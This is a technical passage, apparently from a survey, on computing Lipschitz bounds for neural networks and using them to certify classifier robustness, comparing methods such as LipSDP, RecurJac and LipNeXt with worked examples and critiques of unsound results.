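For bicycle hire, LipSDP's value of 5,895 is far below the exact constant of 10,802. A valid upper bound can't be below the constant, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. The smaller wine network with ReLU has the same problem. LipSDP-Network, the most accurate version of LipSDP, gave 1.30, but the exact constant is 1.74. The table's value of 1.84 for this network comes from the version with one weight per neuron.

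In the wine case, the largest gradient norm that the exact algorithm samples on its initial grid is 1.677. This proves that 1.30 is not an upper bound, so the discrepancy does not come from an error in the exact algorithm.

*ExLipBaB* calls the value of 1.30 implausible without explaining it. The likely cause is that LipSDP-Network is the unsound version, which attaches weights to pairs of neurons. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) had already shown that the theorem behind this version is false. Its counterexample is a small network that approximates a cosine and so has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, but the semidefinite program allows arbitrarily small bounds. The solver may also have contributed to the error for the bicycle hire network, because the two sound versions of LipSDP failed to converge on it.

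Jordan and Dimakis used LipSDP-Network, the unsound version, and it was also used in the test on the abalone network with ReLU. It searches over all the weights allowed by the sound version with one weight per neuron, and more, so its bound can only be equal or smaller. A sound LipSDP bound would therefore have been at least 114% too large on MNIST. On the abalone network, the close match between 11.22 and 11.21 may be a coincidence.

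The simplest fix is to drop the weights on pairs of neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) does this and notes that it avoids the known counterexamples. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) instead links neurons soundly, using constraints that hold jointly for all neurons because every neuron applies the same function. On a small test network, these constraints lowered the 2-norm bound from 1.2528 to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so together they determine the constant to four decimal places without an exact algorithm.

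### What sampling can show

The lower bound from randomly sampled gradients can refute a false upper bound, as in the wine example, and it limits how loose a valid upper bound can be. But it may be far below the true constant, because the sample may miss the steepest piece if that piece is small.

This can easily happen in the example network if we extend its box so that x₁ runs from −1 to 2.001 instead of from −1 to 1. The third neuron is on only in the strip beyond x₁ = 2, where the Jacobian's norm is 4. Everywhere else the norm is at most 2. The strip takes up 0.03% of the box, so 1,000 random points miss it with a probability of 72%, and the search then returns 2 instead of 4.

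With many inputs, even a wide piece can have a tiny volume. A piece that covers 99% of the range of each of 784 inputs fills only 0.04% of the box. Grids have the same weakness. With the 11 inputs of the wine data, five million grid points amount to only about four values per input. On the larger wine network with MaxMin, such a grid gave a norm of 1.63, although the constant is 4.23.

CLEVER tries to correct for the missed points. In the tests of Jordan and Dimakis it worked as follows:

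1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points and compute the gradient norm at every point.
2. Keep only the largest norm in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these 500 maxima. This type of distribution has a finite upper end, and extreme-value theory suggests it for the maxima of large samples from a bounded quantity.
4. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate.

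The estimate may be too small or too large because it extrapolates beyond the largest gradient in the sample. It was 37% too small on MNIST and 28% too large on the synthetic data. If no batch contains a point from the steepest piece, the fit can't recover that piece's slope from the 500 maxima. On MNIST, the fit used 512,000 gradients but did little better than the largest of 1,000 gradients, which was 42% too small.

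Nazarov and colleagues instead choose the sample points adaptively. They divide the region into parts and score each part by the largest norm found there so far plus a bonus, which is larger for parts with few samples and for those with widely varying norms. They take the next point from the part with the highest score and occasionally cut that part in half. They tested the method on networks that tell MNIST 1s from 7s and report the best of five runs.

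| Hidden layers | Gradients sampled | Largest norm found | LipMIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,000 | 77.08 | 77.09 (exact) |
| 8, 8 | 10,000 | 79.02 | 79.25 (exact) |
| 20, 20 | 150,000 | 290.1 | 349.7 (exact) |
| 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | 89.9 | 114.5 (stopped after 2 min) |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 100,000 | 94.1 | 519.7 (stopped after 5 min) |

On the two smallest networks, the adaptive search and uniform sampling with the same number of points are both nearly exact. On the network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the adaptive search gives an estimate 17% below the true constant, and uniform sampling gives one 21% below. The adaptive search took 45 seconds on this network, while LipMIP computed the exact constant in 6.

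For the deepest network in the table, LipSDP gave a bound of 429. This is at most 356% too high, because the true constant can't be smaller than the sampled value of 94.1. The bound could be much closer to the constant, since sampling on deep networks may miss the steepest pieces. Nazarov and colleagues make the same comparison but mistakenly describe 356% as the minimum error.

### The effect of region size

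A smaller region can have a smaller constant, and it also makes the constant easier to bound. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, *ExLipBaB* gives the exact constant on boxes of increasing size around the origin:

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| unlimited | 4.23 | 377 s |

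On the smallest box, the constant is only 22% below the global one, but the computation is more than 70 times as fast because the algorithm has far fewer pieces to examine.

Relaxations lose accuracy quickly as the region grows. Shi and colleagues measured this on a perceptron with 16 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer. The distance in the table is the largest change allowed in each input.

| Distance | Exact constant | RecurJac | Linear bounds with branch and bound |
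|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | unknown | 20.25 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | unknown | 65.28 | 32.70 |

The layer product for this network is 33.02 at every distance. At 0.2, RecurJac's bound is twice the layer product, and the linear bounds are barely smaller than the layer product even after a minute of branch and bound. LipSDP gave 27.27, which would be the best value at that distance if the version used were sound. On a network of this size, global methods are fast enough to run alongside a local one, so it is practical to compute both and keep the smallest valid bound.

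On deep networks, a local bound can be smaller than a global one by many orders of magnitude. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons in the 2-norm. Its layer product is 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the Jacobian's norm at the centre of the ball is 0.0015. As the ball's radius shrank from 5 to 0.0003, their bounds fell steadily and approached 0.0015. The most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and the faster one at 1/125.

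The Jacobian norm at the centre of a ball is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. For the smallest balls, the upper bound is close to this norm, so it is nearly exact. These balls are the easiest case because the network uses leaky ReLU, so a small enough ball lies inside a single affine piece. At larger radii, we can't tell how much of the growth in the upper bound comes from the constant rather than the relaxation.

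Xu and Sivaranjani also compared their local bounds over balls of radius 1 with LipSDP's bounds on random networks. On networks with up to 25 layers, their most accurate variant was about as tight as LipSDP. The variant's bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than LipSDP's with 40 layers of 100 neurons, and more than 10⁹ times smaller with 60 layers of 120 neurons.

These ratios don't measure LipSDP's error, because LipSDP bounds the global constant, which may be far larger than the constant on the ball. The full semidefinite program was also too slow for the deeper networks, so each network was cut into blocks of ten layers and the blocks' bounds were multiplied. Like the layer product, this product ignores whether the worst directions of successive blocks line up.

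### Comparisons across norms

For a network with 784 inputs and a single output, the constant can be up to 784 times as large when input changes are measured in the ∞-norm as when they are measured in the 1-norm. So the bound of 397 for the MNIST perceptron and the constant of 4.23 for the wine network don't show that the perceptron is more sensitive. The constant also depends on the input units, and is 255 times smaller for pixels between 0 and 255 than for pixels between 0 and 1.

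Converting a bound between norms can distort its error, even when the error is measured relative to the exact constant. The LipSDP error of 114% on MNIST includes a conversion factor of 28, which is exact only if all 784 entries of the gradient have the same size. If instead 100 entries had the same size and the rest were zero, the 1-norm of the gradient would be only 10 times the 2-norm. The conversion alone would then make the bound 2.8 times too large, an error of 180%. The measured 114% could therefore come entirely from the conversion.

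Jordan and Dimakis repeated the MNIST test with input changes measured in the 1-norm, where LipSDP's bound appears to be 16,147% too large. They again multiplied the bound by 28, but this time no conversion was needed. A vector's 2-norm is never larger than its 1-norm, so a bound per unit of 2-norm change also holds per unit of 1-norm change. Without the factor, LipSDP's bound is 5.8 times the exact constant instead of 162 times.

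## How does a tighter bound give a larger robustness guarantee?

For many trained networks, an attacker can easily compute a small change that turns an input into an adversarial example, though random noise rarely does so. A Lipschitz bound rules out such changes within a certified radius. This radius is the margin divided by the bound, up to a cap, so halving the bound can double the radius.

### The margin certificate

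Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for individual inputs. Let c be the class that the network predicts at the input x, and let f_c be its score. Its lead over another class j is

g_j(z) = f_c(z) − f_j(z),

and the prediction stays the same as long as every lead is positive. Now take the ball of radius R around x, measured in the p-norm, and let L_j be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of g_j on that ball.

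1. Change the input by some δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ R, so that x + δ is still in the ball.
2. By the definition of a Lipschitz bound, the lead falls by at most L_j‖δ‖ₚ. Hence g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j‖δ‖ₚ.
3. The right-hand side is positive if ‖δ‖ₚ is less than g_j(x)/L_j.
4. The prediction is safe if this holds for every other class.

No change smaller than

min(R, min_j g_j(x)/L_j)

can therefore alter the class. If the same L is valid for every lead, the formula becomes min(R, margin/L).

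Because a ball is convex, the largest q-norm of the gradient of g_j over the ball is a valid Lipschitz constant L_j, where q is the exponent dual to p. Step 2 requires only a Lipschitz bound, so the argument also applies to ReLU networks.

A class with a lower score than the runner-up can determine the radius. If the runner-up's score is 2 below the winner's and its L_j is 10, it allows a radius of 0.2. If another class's score is 3 below the winner's but its L_j is 30, that class limits the radius to 0.1.

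The certified radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input where the prediction changes. The size of the change used in a successful attack is an upper limit on that distance. For a linear classifier, whose gradients are constant, Hein and Andriushchenko show that the certified radius equals the true distance. For other networks, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance unless the predicted class's lead over class j shrinks at the full rate L_j all the way to the decision boundary.

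### Choosing the ball

The cap at R is necessary because L_j bounds the network's steepness only inside the ball. If the network is flat there, margin/L is infinite, but the class may still change just outside the ball.

A larger ball raises the cap, but it can also raise L. For example, suppose that a classifier with one input has the lead

g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1).

The lead is 2 at x = 0. It falls at a rate of 1 until x = 1, then at a rate of 5, and reaches zero at x = 1.2.

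| Radius R of the ball | Lipschitz constant L | 2/L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best choice is R = 1, which we can find by bisection. If margin/L is at least R, then R is certified and we try a larger ball; otherwise we try a smaller one. Each trial requires a new Lipschitz bound.

In this example, the best ball still certifies only 1 out of a possible 1.2. Zhang and colleagues recover the rest by using several balls at once. Write L(t) for the bound on the ball of radius t. A point at distance t from x lies in that ball, so the lead can change there at a rate of at most L(t). Over a distance r, it can therefore fall by at most

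∫₀ʳ L(t) dt,

which is never more than L(r)·r. In the example, the integral is 1 at r = 1 and grows by 5 per unit of distance after that, so it reaches 2 at r = 1.2, the true distance. In practice, Zhang and colleagues divide the radius into 30 steps and use the bound for the outer ball of each step, which keeps the result valid.

Bounding the Lipschitz constant over a ball instead of the whole input space can give a much larger guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko note that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant within each class and change sharply between classes. Those sharp changes alone would determine its global Lipschitz constant, which would be needlessly large for inputs far from them. On their networks with one hidden layer, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones, which makes the certified radius up to eight times larger, as long as it stays within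 the cap.

For images, the region can be smaller still. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so we only need to bound the gradient on the part of the ball within those limits. This part is convex because it is the intersection of a ball and a cube.

### Score differences and whole output vectors

Many methods bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole output vector instead of the individual leads. Brau and colleagues give the certificate for this case. If L bounds the constant with both input and output measured in the p-norm, the certified radius is

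margin / (2^(1/q) · L),

again capped at R if L is local. The extra factor comes from Hölder's inequality. A lead is the output vector multiplied by a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has q-norm 2^(1/q), so a lead can change by up to 2^(1/q) times as much as the output vector. The factor is 2 for the ∞-norm, √2 for the 2-norm and 1 for the 1-norm. For the ∞-norm, the worst case is that the winner's score falls by the full amount while another score rises by the same amount.

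The two outputs of the example network can be read as class scores. At (0.5, −0.5), only the second neuron is on and the output is (−1, 1), so class 2 leads by 2. The ball of radius 0.5 around this point fits inside the box [−1, 1]², so the bounds already computed for the box apply throughout the ball, and the certified radius is capped at 0.5.

We can also bound the lead directly, by subtracting the first row of the output weights from the second. This gives

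y₂ − y₁ = 2h₂ − 2h₃,

in which the first neuron cancels. The table compares the two approaches.

| Method | Bound on the output vector | Certified radius | Bound on the lead | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 8 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Layer product without the third neuron | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Intervals for each Jacobian entry | 3 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Exact constant | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

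The nearest input where class 2 loses its lead is the origin, at a distance of 0.5, where both inputs have changed by 0.5 and both scores are 0. As the bound on the output vector falls from 8 to 2, the certified radius grows fourfold, to 0.5. Bounding the lead directly gives the same radius with methods that need much less computation.

With the exact constant, the two approaches certify the same radius in this example, but in other cases their radii can differ by any factor. For example, adding 100x₁ to both scores leaves every prediction and every lead unchanged, so the direct bound still certifies a radius of 0.5. However, the constant of the output vector rises from 2 to 102, and the radius it certifies drops to about 0.01. Bounding the leads is therefore better for a classifier whenever the method allows it.

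### What the certificate covers

A certified prediction is stable but may be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong nearby. A classifier that gives every image the same label has an unlimited certified radius at every input. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen distance.

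The guarantee also holds only for the norm in which the radius was computed. At (0.5, −0.5), class 2 loses its lead at a distance of 0.5 in the ∞-norm, 0.71 in the 2-norm and 1 in the 1-norm. Converting a certified radius to another norm can shrink it by as large a factor as such a conversion can loosen a Lipschitz bound. For an image with 784 pixels, the factor can be 28 when converting from the 2-norm to the ∞-norm.

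Some changes that people hardly notice are large in all of these norms. Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel can turn black pixels white, which is the largest possible change in the ∞-norm. A certificate for small changes to each pixel does not cover such a shift.

### How large are the radii for image classifiers?

The bounds of Shi and colleagues for image networks give an idea of the radii one can expect. Suppose that an image has a margin of 10, which is generous. After softmax, the predicted class is then about 22,000 times as probable as any other. For the MNIST perceptron, the average bound on the output vector was 397 in the ∞-norm, so the certified radius is

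10 / (2 · 397) ≈ 0.0126.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius is about 3.2 grey levels out of 255, so the tighter bound covers every change of up to three levels per pixel. With the layer product of 3,257, the radius would be only 0.4 grey levels. That would certify nothing useful, because a pixel in a stored image can't change by less than one grey level.

For the larger networks, even the tighter bounds are too loose to give a useful guarantee. The TinyImageNet network with four convolutional layers had a bound of 25,096, which gives a radius of 0.05 grey levels for the same margin. Certifying a change of one grey level would require a margin of almost 200. For the CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, the radius is about a thousandth of a grey level.

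These figures probably understate what the method can do. Shi and colleagues computed each bound on a ball of fixed size, and a smaller ball may have a much smaller bound. Bounding the leads directly could also help. But these improvements would have to reduce the bound at least twentyfold before the TinyImageNet network could be certified against a change of one grey level.

Zhang and colleagues searched for the best radius using the integral over growing balls. They tested MNIST networks of three and four layers with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. One version of each network was trained normally, and the other was trained on images that an attacker had altered by up to 0.3 per pixel. The table gives the ∞-norm radius, averaged over 100 images, within which the prediction is certified not to change to the class with the second-highest score.

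| Network | Training | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 3 layers | with attacked images | 0.096 | 0.116 |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 4 layers | with attacked images | 0.042 | 0.074 |

RecurJac's tighter bounds increase the radius by 20% to 74%, with a larger gain for the deeper network. A radius of 0.116 is about 30 grey levels, which is enough to be visible but still well below the 0.3 used in training. The experiment can't show whether the network or the bound is responsible for that gap. The figures also cover only one competing class per image, while a full guarantee would need the smallest radius over all nine.

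### Lipschitz bounds and direct verification

Zhang and colleagues compared RecurJac only with Fast-Lip, another Lipschitz method. Many verifiers instead bound the network's outputs directly, without the Jacobian. Given an input and a distance, such a verifier tries to prove that the predicted class outscores every other class at all points within that distance. A complete verifier always either proves this or finds a counterexample, which is a point where the class changes. For a ReLU network, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so many verifiers use relaxations and sometimes return "unknown".

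For a single input, a complete verifier can always certify a radius at least as large as a Lipschitz bound can, because it can find the true distance by bisection. It also solves a simpler problem, without the backward pass that LipMIP adds.

A Lipschitz bound discards information that a direct verifier keeps. It records how fast the lead can change, but not whether the lead rises or falls. Take a classifier with the lead

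g(x) = 2 + 5 ReLU(x)

at the input x = 0. The lead never drops below 2, and interval arithmetic on the output proves this at once for every x. But the slope is 5 to the right of 0, so the Lipschitz certificate is only 2/5 = 0.4. Integrating over smaller balls doesn't help, since every ball around 0 includes points with slope 5. A lead that goes up and down steeply without ever approaching zero causes the same problem.

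Relaxed verifiers also lose information, and they aren't always better than a Lipschitz bound. In the example network at (0.5, −0.5), let each input change by up to r. Interval arithmetic gives y₂ ≥ 1 − 2r and y₁ ≤ 4r − 1, so class 2 is safe for r below 1/3. The interval bound on the Jacobian of the output vector gives the same radius. Applying interval arithmetic to the difference 2h₂ − 2h₃ instead gives a lower limit of 2 − 4r and the exact radius of 0.5.

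Getting both results often takes little extra work. RecurJac starts by computing pre-activation bounds with a method that can also bound the outputs. Extending that calculation to the predicted class's leads over the other classes tests robustness directly, and one can then keep the larger radius.

More recently, Brau and colleagues (2026) compared methods by the type of guarantee and the computation required instead of by measured radii. Formal verifiers certify an existing network without making it more robust, and Brau and colleagues consider even the relaxed ones too slow for systems that must respond almost in real time. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, so its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A network built to have a known Lipschitz constant needs just one forward pass, because the certificate follows from the margin.

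The local bounds in the experiments above don't have this speed advantage, because each image needs a new calculation, and often several to find a good radius. A direct verifier is usually the more natural choice for certifying one prediction of an ordinary trained network.

### Guarantees for whole regions

A Lipschitz bound is more useful when the question concerns many inputs because, as Jordan and Dimakis point out, it supports claims about large parts of the input space, while most robustness certificates cover the neighbourhood of one input. On the example's box, the lead of class 2 has Lipschitz constant 4. At any point of the box where class 2 leads by m, no change smaller than m/4 that stays in the box can remove that lead. At (0.5, 0.25) the lead is 0.5, so the radius is 0.125. Computing this radius takes one forward pass and no new bound, since the constant holds for the whole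 box.

The Lipschitz constant also limits how much the output can change, which matters when the output is a quantity such as a steering angle or a price. A classifier's certificate doesn't limit how far the scores move, as long as their order stays the same.

Jordan and Dimakis suggest using Lipschitz bounds to certify individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Given a suitable distance between people, one can define this requirement as a limit on the model's Lipschitz constant.

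The difficult part is choosing the distance. It has to reflect which differences between people should matter, and an ordinary p-norm of the input data generally doesn't. A weighted norm can give some features less influence, and you can use one by rescaling the inputs before computing the bound. If the distance ignores a feature such as sex, two people who differ only in that feature are at distance 0, so the condition holds only if that feature has no effect on the output.

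Other applications use the bounds on individual Jacobian entries, before they are combined into a norm. If an entry of the gradient stays positive or negative throughout a ball, the gradient can't be zero there, so the ball contains no local minimum or saddle point where a gradient-based attack could get stuck. Zhang and colleagues looked for the largest such ball around 500 MNIST images of the digit 1, using networks with 2 to 10 layers. The radius was unlimited for the two-layer network and shrank steadily as they added layers. They conclude that the best attack is harder to find on deeper networks. But RecurJac's bounds also become looser with depth, which would shrink the radius even if the networks were equally easy to attack.

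The sign of a Jacobian entry also shows whether the output always rises with a particular input. Someone might want a model that predicts income never to lower its prediction because a person has more education. Shi and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, using a network with four layers and 512 neurons in each hidden layer to predict whether a person's income is high or low. For each of the first 100 test examples, they varied one feature over its whole range in the data and kept the others fixed. If the lower bound on the derivative of the high-income score is positive on that range, the score rises throughout.

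| Feature | Proved increasing with RecurJac | Proved increasing with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved a decreasing score for any example. The tighter linear bounds settle a few more cases for every feature. Shi and colleagues infer from the low figures for capital gain and loss that the model learned little monotonicity for those features. The test can't establish this, because a failed proof that a score rises may mean either that the score sometimes falls or that the bound is too loose.

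## Can training make the bound tighter?

Training can reduce a Lipschitz bound by lowering the network's true constant, or by shaping the network so that an easily computed bound comes closer to that constant. Either change increases a classifier's certified radii only if the bound shrinks by a larger factor than the margins. For example, dividing all of the classifier's outputs by 10 also divides the constant, every bound on it and every margin by 10, so each certified radius stays the same.

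### How the constant changes during training

In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis tracked the exact constant during training. They trained small networks with two inputs and three hidden layers on 256 synthetic points, and ran LipMIP on the unit square after every 25 passes through the data. The constant rose under every training method they tried. On the network trained without regularization, the gap between the faster estimates and the exact value also widened, although part of this may just reflect the constant's growth.

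An ℓ2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, led to a larger constant than no penalty. One possible reason is that smaller weights lower the layer-product bound, but this is only an upper bound, so the true constant can still rise. Adversarial training, which replaces each training input with a version that an attacker has altered, led to the smallest constant. The comparison covers one architecture and one dataset, so it doesn't show that an ℓ2 penalty usually raises the constant.

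### Training neurons to stay constant

Leaving out the third neuron, which is off throughout the box, halved the example network's layer-product bound. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds this step into training. For each training image, the method computes pre-activation bounds, deletes the weight-matrix rows and columns that belong to constant neurons, and multiplies the 2-norms of the reduced matrices.

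An ordinary ReLU is constant only where its input is negative. Huang and colleagues therefore cap each ReLU's output at a limit θ, learned separately for each neuron, so that the neuron is also constant if its input stays above θ. An extra loss term encourages inputs to stay outside the sloped range between 0 and θ.

Their appendix contains a small example with two hidden layers. Both hidden weight matrices are diagonal with entries 3, 2 and 1, and the output is the sum of the last three hidden values. The input may move by up to 0.1 in the 2-norm from (1, −1, 0). The ordinary layer product is 3 · 3 · √3 ≈ 15.6, and deleting constant neurons gives the following values:

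| Activation | Neurons that vary in each layer | Local bound | Exact local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | first and third | 12.7 | 9.06 |
| ReLU clipped at 1 | third | 1 | 1 |

Clipping changes the function, so it lowers the constant as well as the bound. Here it also closes the gap between them.

During training, Huang and colleagues add √2·ε·L to the score of every wrong class, where ε is the distance to certify and L is the local bound for that image. They then compute the loss from the resulting scores, which are the worst the bound allows. They compare the result with BCP, an earlier method that relies more on global bounds. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a network with six convolutional layers, with ε = 36/255 in the 2-norm.

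| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCP, ReLU | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, clipped ReLU | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Huang and colleagues, clipped MaxMin | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, which are about 10 points apart for both ReLU networks. The gain therefore seems to come more from a better network than from a tighter certificate. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the local bound restraining the network only near the training images, which lets the network be steeper elsewhere. Early in training, its global bound was indeed larger than BCP's. They show the bounds only as curves, in which the local bound always lies below the global one.

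The local bound improves certified accuracy more on a network that was trained with it. Applying it to the finished BCP network raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. On the network trained with the local bound, certified accuracy is 51.0% with the global bound and 54.3% with the local one.

### Replacing undecided neurons with linear ones

Linearity grafting replaces some of the undecided ReLUs with straight lines γt + ω. A line has the same slope everywhere, so a bounding method needs no relaxation for it. Earlier work used grafting to reduce the number of undecided neurons. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose which neurons to graft by their likely effect on the bound. They start from an adversarially trained network and score each neuron by the width of its input range times its largest relevant weight in the next layer.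 After grafting, they continue adversarial training, which also adjusts γ and ω. They add a loss term meant to push the remaining undecided neurons towards always on or always off, though the formula as printed only pushes them towards off.

The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 per colour value. A complete verifier with a time limit determined the certified accuracy.

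| Training | Local constant | Unaltered images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1% | 63.0% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial, then grafting | 16.63 | 71.1% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Certified training with interval bounds | 20.82 | 61.5% | 51.8% | 49.5% |

Grafting made the network less accurate, both on unaltered images and under attack, but much easier to verify. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy shrank from 26 points to 4. Two newer certified training methods do better, reaching 57.0% and 58.3% certified accuracy with about 71% accuracy on unaltered images, but training with them took almost five times as long as training a grafted network without the extra loss term.

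The reported constants are probably bounds or estimates, since exact methods can't handle a network of this size. Han and Kim also claim to prove that grafting with a slope of at most 1 never raises the local constant, which is false. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but replacing its first neuron with the line x/2 gives a slope of 3/2 for negative x. Their proof uses the width of the computed output range divided by 2ε, which isn't an upper bound on the constant. For a single ReLU on [−1, 1], where ε = 1, the outputs run from 0 to 1, so this quantity is 1/2, but the constant is 1.

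The choice of neurons also matters less than the theory suggests. Grafting the lowest-scoring neurons instead of the highest-scoring ones gave a constant of 17.49 and a certified accuracy of 51.7%, almost the same as before.

### Building the constant in

One can make the layer product tight by designing a network whose layers have no mismatched worst directions. An orthogonal matrix Q, for which QᵀQ is the identity, preserves the 2-norm of every vector, so it stretches all directions equally. Sorting a vector's entries also preserves its norm. If a network contains only square orthogonal matrices and sorting activations, its Jacobian is orthogonal on every piece, and the layer product of 1 is the exact Lipschitz constant on every region with an interior.

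Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, combined GroupSort with orthogonal weights for this reason. ReLU doesn't suit this design because it discards part of the gradient when it switches a neuron off. Anil et al. prove that a ReLU network whose weight matrices have 2-norm at most 1 can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if the network is linear.

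Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the weight matrices orthogonal during training. The first is a penalty on QᵀQ − I, which is simple but makes them only approximately orthogonal. The second is to compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters, for instance as exp(A − Aᵀ), which is orthogonal for every square matrix A. The third is to use an optimizer whose updates stay within the set of orthogonal matrices.

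A 1-Lipschitz network certifies each prediction in one forward pass, but the loss still has to reward large margins, or the certified radii will be close to zero. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary network with a 1-Lipschitz one on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24.

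Brau and colleagues chose not to rank the designs in their October 2026 tutorial. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reported the best results up to January 2026 on most benchmarks. Their networks have up to 2 billion parameters and replace convolutions with shifts of the image. The table gives certified accuracy at a 2-norm distance of 36/255.

| Dataset | LipNeXt, unaltered images | LipNeXt, certified | Best earlier design, certified |
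|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |

In 2021, Huang and colleagues' best network certified 60.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 23.4% of TinyImageNet images at this distance. On ImageNet, the earlier design came within half a percentage point of LipNeXt with only 86 million parameters, but unlike LipNeXt, it used generated training images. At the larger distance of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4% of ImageNet images, up from 14.2%.

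A distance of 36/255 is small, since changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level is a change of 55/255 in the 2-norm. These percentages can't be compared with those of Han and Kim, who allow changes of up to 111/255 in that norm.

The certificate depends on the constant being correct. Many implementations compute 2-norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a formal analysis that found similar exploitable flaws in the code for GloRo, a well-known training method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust up to a distance within which attacks succeeded. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee also depends on rounding errors.

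### Does the constraint cost expressiveness?

Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant to 1 does not restrict its predictions, since dividing the outputs of any Lipschitz classifier by its constant leaves the predicted classes unchanged. But when the layer product is much larger than the constant, constraining the product flattens the network more than necessary. A common objection to constraining the product is that it rules out useful functions.

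The absolute value function is the simplest example. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but writing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives a layer product of √2 · √2 = 2 in the 2-norm, and no ordinary layered ReLU network can compute it with a smaller product. In the *ExLipBaB* tests of unconstrained networks on this function, the average layer product was closer to the exact constant with GroupSort than with ReLU.

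| Activation | Layer product | LipSDP | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.12 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| GroupSort | 1.62 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Scaling the networks down to a layer product of 1 would leave the average ReLU network with a steepest slope of about 0.37 and the GroupSort network with about 0.62. ReLU networks can learn the function without the constraint, so the problem comes from combining ReLU with the constraint.

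Builders of 1-Lipschitz networks reply that other layers avoid the problem. GroupSort can represent the absolute value exactly with a layer product of 1. It maps x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorts the pair, subtracts the smaller value from the larger, and divides the result by √2. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks with constrained weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Brau and colleagues note, however, that the proof is for the ∞-norm and doesn't carry over directly to the 2-norm. ReLU also works in residual layers, which add their input to their output. One such layer computes x + 2 ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Its constant is 1, although adding the constants of its two terms would give 3. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded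 set.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Accuracy on unaltered images has improved a great deal, though partly because of more data. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy.

### When a local bound is still needed

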